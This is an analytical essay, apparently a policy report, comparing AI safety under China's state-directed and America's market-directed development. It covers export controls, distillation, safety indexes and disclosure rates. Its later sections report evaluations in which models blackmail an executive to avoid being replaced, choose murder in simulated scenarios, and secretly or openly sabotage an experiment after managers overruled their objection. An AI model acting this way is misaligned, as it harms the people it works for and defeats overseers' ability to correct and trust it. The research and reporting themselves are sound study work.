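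The controls may also have increased state direction of Chinese AI, the factor whose effect the comparison is meant to isolate. China's leading chip manufacturer can't buy the best foreign machines, so fewer than half of its chips work, according to Blablová and Rahman. They conclude that such chips need state support to be economically viable. CSIS expects the Chinese government to respond to the chip shortage by pooling computers in enormous clusters, so that at least one Chinese developer can match its American rivals. If officials decided who could use those clusters, the controls would have made AI in China more state-directed. If a researcher later found that safety had changed as state direction increased, the controls might have caused both changes.

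### How scarce chips could affect safety

The most obvious effect of a chip shortage is slower progress at the frontier. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had expected China's computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. Chips rented abroad would have supplied more than two-fifths of that growth. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, but the role of chips is less clear there because the delay was partly due to American companies becoming better at preventing distillation.

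Slower progress lowers the misalignment risk from Chinese models in the short run. It also gives developers more time to test each model, though they may not use it. But a model that arrives after a year's wait may differ more from its predecessor, so experience with the older model would be a poorer guide to its behaviour. The first effect, which the controls were designed to have, is probably the largest for now.

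Scarcity could raise risk by leaving less computing power for safety work. A company with too few chips has to choose between training its next model, serving paying customers and running safety tests that bring in no revenue. Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing power, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that some safety work would suffer more than other work. Testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour mostly means running it many times, which the H20 does well. Blablová and Rahman also report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their models on Huawei's chips and keep Nvidia's for training. Alignment research that repeatedly retrains a model to find out which training caused an unwanted behaviour needs training chips, which are the scarcest.

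However, more chips would not guarantee more testing. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in 2025, and Epoch AI compares its median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China with what xAI alone had at the end of that year. Safety tests also cost little compared with training a frontier model. A shortage of chips probably raises risk by limiting testing, but a developer's priorities seem to matter more.

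Scarcity also pushes developers towards efficient models that they release openly, and the net effect on misalignment risk is hard to predict. Smaller models take less computing power to examine, and outsiders can find problems in open ones, which partly makes up for the developer's lack of chips. But open release also spreads any problems a model has. And when developers publish ways to get more from each chip, everyone needs fewer chips to build a dangerous model, so governments that want to control AI by controlling chips would have more developers to watch.

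Finally, the controls could convince Chinese researchers that a rival is trying to cripple their industry, which may lead them to hurry, keep secrets and distrust foreign warnings about safety. The title of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reflects the mood in November 2026. CSIS expects China to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths, and to keep major breakthroughs secret until it has fully developed them.

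Companies also have legal reasons for secrecy. A developer that trained a model on smuggled chips has reason to withhold details of the training. Using Chinese chips can also be risky. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could violate American export law. A developer could still publish its safety tests without naming its hardware, but a company that keeps its hardware secret is likely to withhold other information too.

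A sense of siege in China would raise risk, but the evidence that one exists comes mostly from American analysts imagining China's response to the controls. The leaked account of Liang's investor meeting describes unhurried researchers, which suggests otherwise.

### Would a different economic system explain leaner models?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier attribute China's smaller, more efficient and freely available models to its different political and economic system. A shortage of chips would also produce such models, because a developer with few chips has to get more out of each one. If it can't serve millions of users itself, it can publish the model and let them run it on their own hardware. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency and adoption to the government's priorities as well as to limited computing power and capital.

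The two explanations predict different behavior from Chinese developers when they have plenty of chips. If the economic system explains lean models, developers should have built them before the controls and should keep building them when chip supplies improve. In June 2021, 16 months before the controls, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters at a time. Still, the laboratory, which could buy Nvidia's best chips at the time, was proud of its model's size.

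Z.ai's recent choices also fit scarcity better than a preference for small models. When it could not finish GLM-5.5 on time, it turned to efficiency and released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters. Liang's faith in larger language models doesn't suggest a preference for small ones either.

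Chip scarcity explains less well why Chinese companies publish their models. Meta, an American company with an enormous supply of chips, published the parameters of its Llama models. A late entrant in any country might give a model away to win users from established rivals. Chinese industrial policy may also favour openness for reasons unrelated to chip scarcity. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models help spread AI through Chinese factories, where its use generates valuable industrial data. If officials encourage companies to publish models for that reason, the economic system explains part of the openness.

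China's economic system might also contribute to efficiency through the shortage of capital Chan mentions. Chinese start-ups have less private money than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the allocation of capital is part of an economic system. But a developer that economises because its investors are poor or cautious is responding to a constraint, and would do the same in Paris or Toronto. Sanders and Schneier are right that leaner AI is possible, but the Chinese evidence gives little support to the idea that a country would get it by adopting China's economic system while keeping its own supply of chips.

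### Could a before-and-after study help?

Comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022, when the first export controls began, would not isolate the controls' effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks later. This makes it harder to adjust for the controls when comparing the two countries.

ChatGPT's release changed nearly everything that such a study would measure. It showed that ordinary people wanted chatbots, and Chinese companies rushed to build them in what state media called the "Hundred Model War". It prompted China's internet regulator to write rules for generative AI. It also made chips scarcer, because demand soared just as the export controls restricted supply. If Chinese developers became hastier or more secretive in 2023, either ChatGPT or the controls could be the reason.

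Researchers often deal with such a problem by subtracting the change in a comparison group that went through one event and not the other. The United States had ChatGPT but no controls on its own chips, so they could calculate:

(China after − China before) − (US after − US before)
= effect of the controls + (ChatGPT's effect in China − ChatGPT's effect in the US)

The second part disappears only if ChatGPT affected both countries equally, which it can't have done because an American company made it. American developers were defending or chasing a lead at home, while Chinese developers were trying to reproduce a foreign product that Chinese citizens could not officially use. The United States also isn't an unaffected comparison group, because the controls freed chips for American buyers and lengthened the American lead.

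There is also very little data from before the controls. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, and few developers anywhere published tests for misalignment before ChatGPT. The controls also barely reduced supply at first, since the A800 and H800 were nearly as good as the chips they replaced. Any sudden change in the last weeks of 2022 would therefore be more likely to come from ChatGPT than from a chip shortage.

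The later changes to the controls offer other dates to study, but each has its own complication.

| Change in the controls | What else was happening |
|---|---|
| October 2023: restrictions on the A800 and H800 | China's generative AI rules were new; Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks that autumn and winter; the first international AI safety summit met in November, with China attending |
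| April 2025: licences for the H20 | DeepSeek-R1 had appeared three months earlier; the United States reversed the decision in July |
| January 2026: easier licensing for the H200 | Sales depended on further approvals, so the supply of chips may hardly have changed |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | American developers were cracking down on distillation |

Companies also saw some of these changes coming. When the department tightened the controls in October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted that the press expected further updates at least once a year. A company that expects a ban can stock up on chips that will keep working for years. The shortage then develops gradually, so a researcher would not find a sharp break.

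The November 2026 rule gives researchers the most promising of these dates to study, because developers now publish more about their models and outside testers examine them regularly. Before the February 2027 deadline, researchers could record how Chinese developers test their models, then check again a year later. Even a clear result would show only how a shortage of chips affects safety. Researchers could then account for one difference between China and the United States, but they still couldn't separate the effect of state direction from the effects of the other differences.

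## How far do the two countries' AI efforts depend on each other?

Export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, but American research, models and safety tests reach them much more easily, and Chinese work also reaches American developers. Each country also gives the other reasons to hurry. These influences could distort a comparison of their economic systems, especially if misalignment also spreads from one country to the other.

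### What Chinese developers took from Western work

Nearly every large language model, Chinese or American, uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Chinese developers also follow a training sequence that American companies made popular. They first train a model to predict text, then use people's ratings of its answers to train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

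After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese developers built their models on Meta's open-weight model Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. They didn't need Llama for long. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than two years after ChatGPT, and Alibaba had started work on its Qwen models well before R1's release. AI scientists elsewhere already knew some of DeepSeek's methods, so the company was not working in isolation.

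How much of a model's behaviour a developer inherits depends on what it borrows.

| What the developer takes | What it does with it | Behaviour that could come along |
|---|---|---|
| A published design or training method | Trains a new model from scratch | Weaknesses of the method, such as rewarding answers that only look good |
| Another model's parameters | Continues training that model | Anything the original learned that later training doesn't remove |
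| Another model's answers | Trains its own model to imitate them | Habits that show in the answers, such as flattery |

If an American company trains its model to flatter customers, a Chinese developer that distils it may end up with a flattering model too, whatever its own funders want. The flattery would then come from the American market, though a tester would record it as a fault in a Chinese model.

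Some models are difficult to assign to either country. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, it also published several smaller models. It started some of them from versions of Llama, which the American company Meta developed, and trained them to reason using R1's answers.

### The dispute over distillation

The leading American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese developers, large and small, were using distillation. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues in the paper that systematic distillation and smuggled and rented chips have kept Chinese developers close to the frontier.

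Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to models that rivals would want to copy. Developers also routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Outsiders have trouble proving that one company has distilled another's model. A Chinese model may resemble an American one because its developers deliberately trained it on the American model's answers, or because they trained it on web pages that happened to include chatbot text, which is now common online.

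American developers have since made their models harder to distil. This helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai had been relying on American models' answers. If Chinese models begin to fail differently from American ones once those answers become scarce, their earlier resemblance probably came from copying. But the new limits on renting chips could also cause such a change, by altering how Chinese developers train their models.

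### Chinese models in Western hands

Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world, including in the United States, and Stanford HAI considers them unavoidable in global AI competition. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has published the parameters of some of its leading ones. Stanford HAI thinks the Chinese government's support for open models was a substantial cause of their success, though not the only one. To that extent, Chinese industrial policy influences which models American companies build on.

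Chinese methods also spread abroad. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 to reason, which relied heavily on rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. Researchers in other countries soon began reproducing the work. This training can also teach a model to cheat if the model finds a way to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Developers in either country who use the method have to deal with that risk.

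The exchange is uneven at the frontier. The leading American developers have stronger models than their Chinese rivals, so they have less reason to copy the answers of Chinese models or build on their parameters. American companies that adapt open-weight models for their customers have much more reason to use Chinese ones.

This dependence makes it hard to attribute harm to one economic system. Suppose an American company adapts a Chinese model, gives it access to customers' accounts and skips most of the testing, and the model then does something nobody intended. The Chinese developer's training and the American company's haste both contributed, so counting the incident against only one country would blame its economic system for the whole failure.

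### Safety methods travel too

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese researchers later signed an American non-profit's statement on extinction risk and attended Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, members of this network created the China AI Safety and Development Association. They launched it alongside an international summit in Paris in February 2025 and described it as China's version of a safety institute.

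China copied the idea of a national safety institute, but its association mainly represents the country abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test companies' models. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would test models itself, though some of its members do. They also think the party's support for it may come more from wanting a part in global discussions than from fearing AI.

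Chinese developers' safety frameworks follow foreign examples more closely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. As in the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, a model's test results determine which precautions its developer must take. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to halt development or withhold the model from the public. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control.

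American-led teams developed two of the Shanghai framework's tests for biological risk, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. WMDP-Bio has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench covers practical research skills such as reading scientific figures and working with DNA sequences. If a test misses a danger, Chinese and American developers that rely on it will miss that danger too.

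Companies' safety promises have spread in a similar way. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories to developers' safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to assess models before release, carry out alignment checks and do "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

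Some Chinese rules have domestic origins. The security assessment for public chatbots, for example, covers whether a model upholds "core socialist values", which no Western framework requires. Shared vocabulary can also hide differences. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), the American think tank SCSP notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A rule about AI *anquan* could therefore concern a model that escapes human control or a rumour that embarrasses the Communist Party.

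Zhang and colleagues write that China, the European Union and American states are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic AI risk. Independent agreement would be good evidence that governments reach these conclusions under any economic system, but Singer and colleagues describe people meeting, signing the same statements and adapting one another's institutions. Similar rules that spread this way show that a safety idea can survive in a different system, but they don't show that each system would have produced it alone.

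### How the race connects the two countries

The two countries would still affect each other if they stopped sharing research, because each side treats the other's progress as a reason to continue. An exchange in September 2026 made this unusually clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve model capabilities more slowly. He argued that progress had sped up since the summer because AI had begun helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

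Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

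Anthropic's CEO thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. But he wanted American developers to slow down without giving up their lead over China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he warned a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and called for continued limits on chip sales, while acknowledging that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

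Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Dave Karpf agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. If the heads of rival companies are willing to consider slowing down together, competition between companies may be easier to restrain than competition between countries.

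Chinese officials reacted mainly to the parts of Amodei's essay about China. The foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry said the essay showed that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of wanting China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang identified a real difficulty, because a slowdown that preserves one side's lead gives the other little reason to join.

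President Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. He said "whoever wins AI, wins", and a day later described the calls for restraint as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). His argument had little to do with any company's profits, so it supports the view that governments can keep a race going for their own reasons.

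Chinese officials were less explicit, and did not say they would slow down if the Americans did. But that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks that accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to obstruct others. SCSP says he wanted stronger party leadership, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, and did not propose slower development. SCSP thinks that Americans argue over safety and speed while the Chinese argue over control and speed, and that much of the speed China wants is in adopting AI. American pressure is therefore a clearer reason for China to make its own chips and models than to rush towards AGI.

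### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Neither side agreed to slow down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

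Before the next US-China meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

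In an interview afterwards, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but its account included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

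These agreements could reduce risk without slowing the race. A warning from one country about an escaped model might let the other protect its networks, and better tests could help developers in both. The agreements would also make the two countries harder to compare. If Chinese developers adopted American testing methods through the dialogue and their models became safer, part of the improvement would come from American practice.

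### Why similar failures prove little

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in several hundred societies, looking for customs that tended to occur together. Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, asked how many of these societies had copied their customs from one another. Ten societies that had taken a custom from the same neighbour would be closer to one observation than to ten. Researchers who compare societies still call this Galton's problem.

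Comparing Chinese and American AI raises the same problem, with only two cases. Suppose a test finds that models from both countries deceive users equally often. This might be because they use the same training methods, or because one was trained on the other's answers, so the result wouldn't show that economic systems have no effect on deception.

A simple model shows how much copying could hide. Let E be the rate at which a country's models would misbehave if its developers had copied nothing from the other country, and B the rate that testers observe. If Chinese models take a share *k* of their behaviour from American ones, and American models take nothing from Chinese ones, then:

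B(China) = (1 − *k*) × E(China) + *k* × E(US)

B(China) − B(US) = (1 − *k*) × [E(China) − E(US)]

Copying multiplies the original difference by 1 − *k*, which leaves a smaller difference to observe. Researchers who knew *k* could divide the observed difference by 1 − *k* to recover the original, but this would also enlarge any measurement error. In the invented example below, the original difference is 10 points and testers can measure the observed one to within 3 points.

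| Share copied (*k*) | Observed difference | Estimate after correcting for copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 ± 3 | 10 ± 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 ± 3 | 10 ± 6 |
| 0.9 | 1 ± 3 | 10 ± 30 |

In the last row, researchers couldn't tell whether Chinese models were originally safer or more dangerous. In practice they also don't know *k*, which probably varies from one behaviour to another. A model may copy another's tone almost perfectly but get its tendency to cheat from another source.

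The race causes a different problem. It can raise risk in both countries by the same amount, in which case its effect cancels out when we subtract one country's risk from the other's. We observe only one world, where the state directs more of AI development in China and the market directs more of it in America. Below, we use invented risks to compare this world with one where states direct AI development in both countries, under two explanations of the race.

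| World | If profit drives the race | If rivalry between governments drives it |
|---|---|---|
| China state-directed, US market-directed | China 40, US 40 | China 40, US 40 |
| Both state-directed | China 25, US 25 | China 55, US 55 |

Under both explanations, we would observe the same thing today, which is no difference between the two countries. Better measurements of Chinese and American models therefore couldn't settle which explanation is right. But moving America to state direction would make both countries much safer if one explanation is right and much more dangerous if the other is.

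### When shared technology helps

Shared technology could also make the comparison fairer. Developers in both countries train transformers by similar methods, so any gap in risk probably comes from something other than the engineering, possibly how each country organises AI development. If China had invented a completely different kind of AI, the engineering itself might explain the gap.

This reply works best when both developers start from the same material and then make their own decisions. For example, a Chinese company and an American one could each retrain the same version of Llama. Both models would start with the same faults, so researchers could attribute later differences to what the two companies did. The reply also works fairly well for some decisions about a finished model, such as whether to publish its test results. Distilling a model's answers doesn't copy its developer's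 publication policy, and Chinese developers could read Western safety frameworks before deciding what to publish.

Copying usually hides differences between the two countries' models rather than creating them, so a large gap that persists despite heavy borrowing is stronger evidence than a finding of no gap. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a congressional committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably be "imbued with authoritarianism". If Chinese models supported censorship despite their Western methods and training material, that would be good evidence for his claim. Finding that Chinese and American models deceive users equally often would be only weak evidence against it, because copying could explain the similarity.

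Holding the engineering constant does not control for the other confounders, including one-party rule, China's late start and its shortage of chips. It can also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Market competition may have favoured the kind of AI both countries now build, because investors wanted products that would sell quickly. If so, the technology is a mediator, and comparing countries that share it leaves out the market's influence on what they both build.

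Comparing the two countries' precautions fails when one country's precautions depend on what the other does. If a Chinese developer relies on American safety tests instead of running its own, the difference in testing exists only because there is a leader to follow. If nobody else had run the tests, the developer might run them itself or release the model without them. We can't tell which from its behaviour as a follower, so that behaviour is a poor guide to how careful state-directed developers would be in the lead.

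## Do safety practice and model behaviour differ?

Comparisons of Chinese and American AI safety often treat four different things as one: what developers disclose, what precautions they take, how their models behave, and how much risk results. A developer might test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long and honest report about a model that misbehaves. A model that misbehaves often might still pose little risk if it is too weak to do much harm or has no access to anything important. The argument over state and market development is about risk, but most of the evidence concerns disclosure, precautions and behaviour.

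### Nine developers, seven reviewers

The broadest comparison of developers' precautions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, one of whom works in China, then graded the companies in six domains and chose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows every overall score and the grades in three domains.

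| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
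| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three companies that failed overall were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem. The failures fit that conclusion, but the four highest scores all belong to American companies, and no Chinese company reached 1. Nationality is still a poor guide to any one company's score, since the American companies range from 0.65 to 2.66 and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese ones. A fair comparison would also have to account for the leading companies having the strongest models.

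Much of the index concerns disclosure. Two of its six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, largely cover what companies publish or sign. Some of the information-sharing indicators involve institutions that Chinese companies have little reason to join, such as the G7's reporting scheme, since China is not a G7 member. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practices. It sent every company a survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. The Western companies Mistral and xAI also did not reply.

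The gap between the countries is widest in risk assessment, which depends on documented testing. The three leading American companies earned a C+ in that domain, and all three Chinese companies earned an F. The gap nearly disappears in current harms, the domain most closely tied to the models themselves, where Z.ai and Alibaba scored one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. But that domain covers privacy, watermarking, military work and responses to harmful requests as well as some tests of honesty, so its grades are weak evidence about misalignment in particular.

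The institute tells each of the three Chinese companies that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than the company's own leadership on safety. This seems a fair judgement of the companies. But if Chinese rules make companies take precautions they would otherwise skip, someone who wants to know whether state direction makes AI safer should count those precautions in full, because the rules are one way that state direction affects safety.

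But the remark doesn't show that China's economic system is responsible. A government can regulate developers without owning them, financing them or setting their commercial goals. Regulation doesn't guarantee a high score, since the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world and its leading developer ranked last.

The highest-scoring companies are also becoming less strict with themselves. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, in some cases because competitors might carry on. Critics of market-led development worry about this kind of pressure. A single edition of the index would show low scores in China but not a falling standard in America.

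### How little Chinese developers publish

In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, which counted safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models. For nine models, or 1.1 percent of the total, the company had published the result by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

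Results that arrive months late can help other researchers, but not a customer deciding whether to install a new model. Late results matter even less for open-weight models, because thousands of people may already have copies.

The 3.6 percent figure exaggerates the problem in two ways. It gives every release equal weight, although a company that publishes open-weight models often releases the same model in several sizes, and then again with small changes. If a company published thorough tests of its strongest model and released 19 lesser variants without tests, SemiAnalysis would put its rate at 5 percent. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer in the world published such tests.

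Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of American releases. The American rate would almost certainly be higher, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models. It would still fall well short of 100 percent, because xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, and Google and Meta have also released plenty of small models. The 3.6 percent figure shows that disclosure is rare in China, but without a comparable American count, it doesn't show how much rarer it is than in the United States.

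### What developers do without publishing

Companies may have run tests without disclosing them, as China Economic Review points out. Chinese developers also have to satisfy regulators, who don't normally publish what they learn. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes a nationwide inspection of registered AI models and services during 2026. Police found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 percent of the companies they inspected, and more than 200 services did not meet the country's cybersecurity requirements. The police did not name the companies or say how many they had inspected.

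The inspection shows that Chinese developers face scrutiny that an index built on public documents would miss, but also that official scrutiny can have little to do with misalignment. A state-led safety benchmark that China began building in July 2026 has a similar focus. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A developer could do well on both the inspection and the benchmark without ever checking whether its model would deceive the people running it.

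Developers probably didn't privately test all 813 releases that came without published safety results. If they had, a few results would surely have come out, because a company that had tested a model carefully and liked the results would want foreign customers to know, and these companies already publish long reports on their models' mathematics and programming scores. Chinese developers therefore likely do less testing for dangerous behaviour than OpenAI or Anthropic, though the difference in testing is probably smaller than the difference in disclosure.

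American practice also looks worse in some respects because companies have described it. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one of its models widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for this. A company that said nothing about its internal use would have avoided the criticism. The institute also found that none of the nine companies had run trials with human volunteers to measure how much its flagship model could help someone cause serious harm.

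### The same tests for both countries' models

Tests of models don't depend on what a developer chooses to reveal. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers in the same fictional scenario. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company, instructed to promote American interests. The company's emails showed that an executive would replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the same executive was hiding an affair. The researchers made it look as though honest objections would fail, ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it resorted to blackmail.

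| Model | Developer's country | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | US | 51% |
| GPT-4o | US | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% |

The two Chinese models' rates covered most of the range. Testing only DeepSeek's model would have made the countries look much alike, while testing only Alibaba's might have led to the conclusion that Chinese models were far safer. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean better values, because a weaker model may fail to notice that it has something to threaten the executive with. Llama's rate rose to 12 percent after a small addition to the instructions, so a model's place in the ranking depends partly on their wording. The instructions also concerned American interests, and models with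 different political training may have interpreted them differently, which the study wasn't designed to test.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a later study by independent researchers, extended this work to 22 models from nine developers. It covered simulated blackmail, espionage and murder under five sets of instructions, which ranged from a safety reminder to outright permission. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0 to 1 percent of runs, even after researchers told them that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 chose murder in every run of at least one condition.

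That is an enormous difference, but Anthropic had made the scenarios public when it published its methods in 2025, so any developer could train its models to behave well in this kind of crisis. The result shows that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed a known fault and that DeepSeek had not, but not whether the American models would also behave better in unpublished scenarios. DeepSeek's model was also weaker than the newest American ones, though that would not explain why it chose the harmful action so reliably.

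*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios. In one, a model working as a research assistant at a fictional AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers have heard the objection but decided to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had another model sort the results. In some runs, the assistant interfered with the experiment and told the team. In other, more worrying runs, it interfered secretly and presented the work as normal.

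| Model | Secret interference (of 20 runs) | Open but unauthorised interference (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| **DeepSeek V4** | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

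Together, the two Chinese models (in bold) interfered in 19 of 40 runs, or 48 percent, and the ten American models in 81 of 200, or about 40 percent. Chance could easily produce that gap in samples this small. DeepSeek V4's eight interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from 22 to 61 percent. The differences between American models are much larger, even between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in more than half its runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

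Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. They developed the scenario mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be unusually good at provoking those models. A version developed on Kimi or DeepSeek might have made the Chinese models look worse. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with every other developer in the table, but Anthropic's models did not do especially well.

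DeepSeek did much worse than the leading American companies in the published scenarios and about the same in the new one. One explanation is that the American companies fixed the known failures without changing the underlying tendency. But the two studies tested different DeepSeek models, and a threat to a model's existence is a different provocation from an experiment it considers unethical. Testing models on more scenarios that no developer has seen would help settle the question.

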